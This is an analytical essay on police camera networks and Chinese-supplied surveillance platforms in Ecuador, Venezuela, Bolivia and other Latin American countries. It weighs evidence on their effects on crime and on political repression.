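From 2013, more than a hundred people worked in a monitoring centre in Montevideo, Uruguay's capital. Police officers there watched the camera footage and called in patrols, which took about five minutes to arrive on average. Munyo and Rossi (2018), in *Police-Monitored Cameras and Crime*, studied 273,700 crimes reported from 2012 to 2014 on the city's 10,868 street segments, 277 of which had cameras by the end of that period.

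Crime on streets with cameras fell by 19% compared with streets that would get them later. The police also began continuous patrols in the same areas, so Munyo and Rossi attribute the fall to cameras and patrols together. Assaults and domestic violence, which mostly happen indoors, did not change, as one would expect if these street measures were responsible.

Munyo and Rossi's finding on displacement is less convincing. In Montevideo, theft and robbery fell by 20% in districts with cameras and by 18% in districts without them, relative to the rest of the country. They conclude that the benefits spread to streets without cameras. However, the government was also raising police pay, hiring officers and buying equipment. Those reforms could have produced the same pattern if they helped Montevideo more than other places. The comparison between streets within the city is less open to this objection.

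Results from other countries vary. Gómez and colleagues cite a study of Stockholm's subway in which crime fell by 25% at central stations but most of the property crime moved outside. They also cite an experiment in Newark, New Jersey, where adding camera operators reduced violent crime and disorder.

No known study of this kind covers ECU-911, VEN911 or BOL-110. Ecuador would have been a good place for one, because its centres opened one after another from 2012. Álvarez-Velasco and Vila-Seoane, who defend the system against other criticisms, leave to future research whether such technology deters crime. The results from Medellín and Montevideo are a poor guide to Ecuador's gang killings, because most of the crimes they cover are thefts and robberies.

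### Does face recognition add anything?

Neither city's study tested face recognition. Face recognition could reduce crime further if it helped police arrest people who would otherwise have committed more crimes, or if fear of being recognized deterred others. Police can count the arrests, but nobody has measured whether that fear deters crime.

In São Paulo, 1,198 people were jailed after facial recognition alerts in six months of 2025, or one for every 33 cameras in the network. About 9% of the people the guards stopped had been misidentified or had a warrant that was no longer valid. At the 2019 festival in Feira de Santana, Bahia, police made about one arrest for every 87,000 faces scanned.

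Some of these arrests probably prevented crimes. But the police might have found some of the same people without the software, and a person wanted for unpaid child support may pose no danger to the public. To estimate the benefit, the city would need to publish what each person was wanted for, how long they had been wanted, and whether crime fell more where the software was running. It would also have to count the harm from mistakes, such as the wrongful detentions in Buenos Aires.

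No known independent evaluation has measured the effect of face recognition on crime in São Paulo or Bahia, so it remains unproven that the technology reduces crime more than ordinary cameras do. São Paulo could run a fairly simple test by switching on face recognition in randomly chosen districts a year before the others and comparing robberies.

### Why cameras keep their support

The successes of these systems are easy to see. A caller knows that the ambulance came, a mayor can publish a video of an arrest, and São Paulo's public counter displays the number of people caught. It is harder to tell whether robberies moved to the next street or whether crime would have fallen anyway.

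Praise for emergency work can also make the cameras seem more effective than anyone has shown. Nearly all the officials Álvarez-Velasco and Vila-Seoane interviewed considered ECU-911 very useful, especially in crises. The European Emergency Number Association certified the service, and it won a regional security prize in 2017. CEIEC cited ECU-911 as a success when offering similar systems to other governments. Li and Wang presented the company's deals with Venezuela and Bolivia as a result of Ecuador's improved security, but Venezuela had announced its deal in August 2013, only 18 months after the first ECU-911 centre opened.

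Officials can cite both low and high crime rates in favour of cameras. When Ecuador's homicide rate was low, its interior minister partly credited the cameras. In June 2026, when the country had about 23 homicides a day, ECU-911's director asked for access to more cameras.

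## Do imported systems change how countries are governed?

A camera network could help a president stay in power even if it doesn't reduce crime, so its political effects need to be studied separately from its effects on crime. Researchers disagree about whether the political effects depend most on the country that supplied the system, the aims of the government that bought it, or the strength of the buying country's courts, press and civil society.

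### Three explanations

One explanation is that China exports its way of governing along with the equipment. *Dark Path* (2026), a paper on China's Belt and Road programme in El Salvador, makes this case for Latin America. It describes the Global Security Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in 2022, as an effort to export China's domestic security model through police advisers, surveillance equipment and training. Two US organisations that promote democracy share the concern. The National Endowment for Democracy's *Data-Centric Authoritarianism* warns that new technology could help Beijing "export authoritarian governance models", and the International Republican Institute's *The Global Expansion of PRC Surveillance Technology* says that one of Beijing's goals is to make Chinese-style social control seem normal abroad.

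Álvarez-Velasco and Vila-Seoane, who defended ECU-911 against this charge, name Steven Feldstein as one of the people making it. According to The Japan Times (2019), his 2019 report for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, called Beijing a global driver of "authoritarian tech" but also counted Japanese and US suppliers. Evan Ellis, who studies China's police ties in the region, fits this group of critics less well because he worries mainly about influence and espionage, which China could pursue without changing how any country is governed.

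The best regional evidence for this explanation comes from Venezuela, whose officials went to Shenzhen in 2008 to study China's identity card. *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (Carter and Carter, 2025) quotes what one of them later told Reuters: "What we saw in China changed everything." But Venezuela copied part of a Chinese model by choice. Hugo Chávez sent the officials, and there is no sign that Beijing asked him to.

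A second explanation gives more weight to that choice, holding that buyers' demand and local politics decide what a system is for. Álvarez-Velasco and Vila-Seoane argue that writers who fear an exported model lack solid evidence of how authoritarianism spreads with the equipment, overlook competing suppliers from the United States, Britain and Israel, and treat small countries as passive. In their account, ECU-911 grew while Correa was distancing Ecuador from the United States and decayed when his successors moved closer again. FPRI's *Don't Blame China for the Rise of Digital Authoritarianism in Africa* (2021) makes a similar argument about Africa and calls for evidence of cause and effect in each country.

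Sheena Greitens, whose 2020 count found Chinese platforms in 80 countries, attributes their spread to both supply and demand. In her testimony to a US congressional commission, *China, Regime Security, & Authoritarian Collaboration* (2025), she distinguishes authoritarian leaders who want help holding on to power from other governments that want to reduce violent crime and find China's help quick and affordable. She expects Beijing to keep exporting authoritarian tools where that serves its interests, but not to impose a single model where that would be unnecessary or counterproductive. The Atlantic Council's *China's Surveillance Ecosystem* (2022) also describes buyers as having their own ambitions and Chinese promotion as shaping what they adopt.

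The third explanation, developed mainly by Carter and Carter, is that these systems strengthen whatever institutions they enter. Autocrats mostly fear mass protest, so they have good reason to use the technology against protest organisers, and few courts or newspapers can stop them. Elected leaders have more to gain from better services and more to lose from a scandal. Feldstein's later work also fits this explanation. Carter and Carter cite his 2021 book for its accounts of governments that bought digital tools and then struggled to use them, and of civil societies that resisted.

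The study's Latin American example is Costa Rica, the fourth-largest recipient of Huawei projects in its data. President Carlos Alvarado quietly created a unit that gathered confidential personal data from other government bodies. In 2020 prosecutors raided the presidential offices, senior officials resigned, and Alvarado disbanded the unit. The case is a good example of strong institutions checking a president, but it provides little evidence about the technology because the unit's data came from government files rather than Huawei equipment.

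Local politics matters in both of the last two explanations, but they differ on whether the technology adds anything. If only demand matters, a determined government would have repressed its opponents about as much with other tools, whereas if the systems amplify existing institutions, the same government represses more after buying them than it would have otherwise.

### Who buys the technology

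Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) collected 1,636 deals for *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* to find out who buys face recognition and related AI. The deals date from 2008 to 2021 and involve companies selling from 36 countries to buyers in 136. The researchers began with the sources behind Feldstein's 2019 report, then searched company websites and news, and had people check each deal. They limited most of the analysis to the 100 largest economies. Chinese companies sold to 83 of those countries and US companies to 57.

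Autocracies and weak democracies were about 22 percentage points more likely than mature democracies to buy surveillance AI from China, after allowing for how often each group bought other advanced Chinese technology. The margin of error is wide, from about 2 to 42 points. US exports showed no such bias. Mature democracies still made more deals overall, averaging 18.2 per country across all suppliers, compared with 8.5 for the other countries.

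The timing of purchases is better evidence of why governments buy Chinese surveillance AI. It suggests that some do so because people are protesting, although the statistical evidence is only just strong enough to take seriously. When unrest in an autocracy or weak democracy rose by one standard deviation, a typical year-to-year swing, the chance that the country bought Chinese surveillance AI that year rose by 7 to 10 percentage points. Purchases did not rise before the unrest did, and mature democracies showed no such pattern. Purchases of American surveillance AI and of other Chinese technology did not rise with unrest, but Chinese arms sales did.

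Other studies disagree about how much democracy matters. Greitens found in 2020 that it had little to do with adoption. Carter and Carter found that autocracies were no more likely to receive Huawei projects once they accounted for population, income and earlier Chinese aid. In a 2025 working paper, Greitens and Edward Goldring found that the best predictor was a country's strategic partnership with China. Beraja and colleagues, however, found that Chinese aid made no difference.

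Part of the disagreement comes from what each team counted. Greitens counted whole safe-city platforms, whereas Huawei's projects include phone networks and training courses. Purchases of face recognition would probably reveal an autocrat's wish to watch opponents more clearly than purchases of phone masts. China also offers governments police and security agreements as well as equipment. Greitens, who co-wrote the Strauss Center's *China's Authoritarian Exports* (2025), has since helped count at least 205 such agreements with more than 74 countries, signed from 2006 onward.

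### The selection problem

Beraja and colleagues also compared 46 autocracies and weak democracies on an index of how fair, peaceful and open to observers their elections were. Countries that bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest saw a larger decline in the index between the mid-2000s and about 2020. An increase of one standard deviation in these purchases was associated with a fall of 0.5 to 0.7 points, which is large because the index's standard deviation among these countries is about 0.6. Mature democracies showed no clear decline. Purchases from the United States were associated with a similar but less precisely measured fall, which weakens the case that a specifically Chinese model is to blame.

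Of the 21 countries that bought an above-average amount of surveillance AI during unrest, one became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought less. This difference is based on only six transitions. If purchases had no effect and the six transitions were distributed at random, a gap at least this large in the same direction would still appear about one time in nine.

The researchers do not claim that the imports caused the decline. They suggest that both may result from a government's decision to tighten control. This is the problem of selection, which an invented example makes clearer. Suppose 50 governments plan to repress their opponents and 50 do not. Thirty of the planners buy cameras, and so do ten of the others. The cameras have no political effect whatever. Elections get worse in 40 of the planners' countries and in five of the others, at the same rate among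 buyers and non-buyers within each group. That gives

buyers: (24 + 1) ÷ 40 ≈ 63%

non-buyers: (16 + 4) ÷ 60 ≈ 33%

Elections got worse almost twice as often in countries that bought cameras, but the cameras did not cause the decline. Governments buy surveillance systems during unrest, which is also when they arrest people and close newspapers, so a simple correlation will tend to overstate the technology's effect.

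Carter and Carter try to get around this problem. They study 153 Huawei projects, worth roughly $1.6 billion, in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. Their method, the generalised synthetic control, first uses countries without a project to estimate how repression changes with events that affect many countries at once. It then measures how strongly each recipient followed those changes in at least five years before its project. From this it predicts what would have happened without Huawei:

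effect = observed repression − predicted repression

The repression scores come from V-Dem, an academic project in which experts rate countries' politics. These are the average effects of projects worth at least $250,000, each with its standard error, a measure of uncertainty:

| Kind of digital repression | Autocracies | Democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Internet filtering | 0.28 ± 0.09 | 0.14 ± 0.06 |
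| Internet shutdowns | 0.32 ± 0.08 | −0.12 ± 0.11 |
| Social media monitoring | 0.28 ± 0.12 | 0.21 ± 0.11 |
| Arrests for online content | 0.19 ± 0.06 | −0.09 ± 0.15 |

Carter and Carter estimate that the increases within autocracies equal 10 to 25% of the average gap between autocracies and democracies. The effects tend to be larger for bigger projects and take a year or two to appear. They found no clear or consistent effect in democracies.

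Democracies and autocracies differ clearly on internet shutdowns, but not on social media monitoring, the outcome closest to surveillance. The democracies' figure for monitoring is three-quarters of the autocracies', and the difference is well within the margin of error. The data therefore do not establish that democratic institutions protect people from being watched, though those institutions may well protect people from having their internet cut off.

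The method also only partly solves the selection problem. Carter and Carter allow for protests, coups, elections and income, and their predictions closely match the recipients before the projects began. But if a president decides to crack down and signs with Huawei in the same year, the method counts everything the president does next as Huawei's effect. An expert might also rate a country as more repressive after reading about its Chinese equipment. In their online appendix, Carter and Carter (2024) test for this and find no similar rise in rated repression after other Chinese aid or arms sales, and much the same results with Freedom House's ratings. Undisclosed contracts, however, make Huawei's effect look smaller because they put some of its customers in the comparison group.

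The study has a more basic limitation for Latin America, because all four outcomes concern the internet and about 90% of the money went to communications projects. Bolivia and Venezuela are among the recipients, but the data do not include CEIEC's camera platforms. The Beraja team's data come mostly from announcements, which are evidence that someone signed a deal but not that anyone used the system.

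Newer work has not settled the question. *Can Big Brother Travel?* (2025), a University of Chicago thesis on surveillance exports and protest, concludes that earlier scholars substantially overstated China's export of digital repression. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI makes authoritarian practices easier under any type of government because it reduces the cost and labour of watching people. Evidence from Argentina gives this argument some support. The authorities there have approved "cyberpatrolling", the monitoring of what people post online, and Ximena Cuzcano of Derechos Digitales told Lanza that they do it without oversight. However, she was describing a practice in one democracy and did not measure how much technology had increased it.

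### One supplier, three countries

Another way to test for an effect is to compare Ecuador, Venezuela and Bolivia. All three bought a national surveillance platform from CEIEC under left-wing presidents on good terms with the Chinese government, and their politics then diverged.

| Country | Residents per camera | The leader who bought the system |
|---|---|---|
| Ecuador | About 3,000 in 2026 | Correa left office in 2017, and his successor turned against him |
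| Venezuela | About 6,400 in 2026 | Maduro stayed after a disputed election in 2024, until US forces removed him in January 2026 |
| Bolivia | About 22,000 in 2019, first phase only | Morales resigned less than three months after opening the system |

A CEIEC platform is not enough to keep a leader in power. Morales fell and Correa's movement lost the presidency, although both governments had one. Buying such a platform also does not inevitably lead to Venezuelan-style rule. Ecuador has had its platform the longest and has about twice as many cameras per resident as Venezuela, but its presidents have continued to hand over power after elections.

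Bolivia's experience suggests that imported surveillance systems depend on police loyalty, which a government cannot import. By November 2019, police units were mutinying against Morales, and a network that needs officers to watch the screens and make arrests is of little use to a leader they no longer obey.

Three cases cannot show that the platforms had no effect, however. BOL-110 was two months old when the protests began, so Morales's fall is weak evidence about how a mature system would perform. Correa did not run for re-election in 2017, so that election did not test whether ECU-911 could help him stay in office. Venezuela had the homeland card, which the other two countries lacked, and its politics had already diverged from theirs during the 14 years that Chávez's movement governed before the camera contract.

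Comparing who stayed in power also cannot detect smaller effects. Cameras might keep one in ten opposition supporters away from protests, which would matter even if the government still fell. Researchers could look for this effect by comparing protests in Ecuadorian cities whose centres opened in 2012 with protests in cities where they opened later, much as the Medellín study did for crime.

### How a platform could affect politics

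A platform could plausibly affect politics in at least five ways. For each, it helps to ask separately whether officials have done it and whether it changed anyone's political behaviour or power:

| Mechanism | Evidence that it happens | Evidence of a political effect |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying protesters | Moderate | Weak |
| Deterring people from attending | Weak to moderate | Weak in Latin America, stronger in China |
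| Tying benefits to loyalty | Strong | Moderate |
| Centralising local policing | Strong | Too early to tell |
| Passing tools to successors | Strong | Weak |

**Identifying protesters.** The summary of Azpúrua and Puyosa's report on Venezuela describes VEN911 as enabling the "rapid identification and targeting of dissidents". The individual prosecutions they trace are weaker evidence of this, since most began with online messages or informers. Police also have less need for street cameras when they can track phones, and Azpúrua and Puyosa cite a disclosure by the Spanish phone company Telefónica that official interception affected more than 1.5 million of its Venezuelan mobile lines in 2021.

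The best-known case of a supplier's staff helping police spy on an opposition leader comes from Uganda and also involved a phone. Carter and Carter recount reports that in 2018 Huawei engineers helped Ugandan police intercept the encrypted messages of Bobi Wine, an opposition leader, and track his location. There are no comparable reports about CEIEC's engineers in Latin America. Cameras have probably helped police identify some protesters in the region, but nobody has measured how many, or whether this weakened their movements.

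People may stay away from a march if they expect a camera to record them, even if nobody is watching the footage. The most relevant causal evidence comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja and colleagues found that local unrest led Chinese authorities to buy more face recognition, and that these purchases then reduced unrest. Fear of the cameras could explain the drop, but so could quicker arrests. Chinese police also have more resources and political backing than most Latin American forces.

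Azpúrua and Puyosa report informal polls from Venezuela that are good evidence that some people distrust the cameras, but not that anyone missed a protest because of the cameras. Some activists did begin to hold smaller meetings and avoid public places, though they had reasons besides the cameras to be afraid.

In Medellín, cameras reduced crime without a rise in arrests, so being watched can change behaviour by itself. But protesters, unlike thieves, often want to be seen and act in crowds of thousands. Mass protests broke out in Ecuador and Bolivia in October 2019 and in Venezuela in July 2024, all in places with CEIEC cameras. Any deterrent effect the cameras had was too weak to prevent these protests.

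**Tying benefits to loyalty.** Venezuela's homeland card is the strongest evidence of political use, because its database recorded people's party membership and whether they had voted. The card's effect on turnout and votes is less certain.

This mechanism depends on a database of people who need help from the state. Cameras add very little to it, so a government that bought only cameras would still have to build the rest of the system. ZTE's role was also smaller than the card's reputation suggests, because another company designed the first platform before ZTE became involved. In Ecuador and Bolivia, there is no evidence that officials have linked welfare payments to CEIEC's platforms.

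A shared surveillance platform makes it easier for a national government to take over systems that cities built. Ecuador's interior ministry took over Quito's camera centre in August 2026, and Bolivia's Law 264 has a similar effect by letting only the police operate the cameras that cities buy. Azpúrua and Puyosa write that Venezuela's government co-opted the cameras of opposition-run municipalities, though they found no direct technical link in Chacao.

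These are changes in who governs, and in Ecuador they happened in a democracy. The platform did not cause them alone, because the ministry had to make a political decision. A government could also take over a municipal police station that had no cameras. But a single order can redirect hundreds of cameras that already feed a national network, which is much quicker than replacing a city's police. It is too soon to know whether the takeover changed policing in Quito or helped anyone win votes.

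Leaders who buy a surveillance system cannot choose who will inherit it. Correa's system passed to Moreno, who became his enemy. Morales's passed to Áñez, and Maduro's to Delcy Rodríguez. Azpúrua and Puyosa conclude from the Venezuelan case that a change of leader is not enough and that someone has to dismantle the apparatus deliberately.

There is therefore strong evidence that the systems survived changes of leader in all three countries, whether by election, resignation or foreign intervention. It is much harder to show that inheriting a system makes a new government more repressive. New governments also had ordinary reasons to keep the systems, which handled millions of emergency calls and welfare payments. In Buenos Aires, judges rather than a new government ordered that face recognition stay switched off for years.
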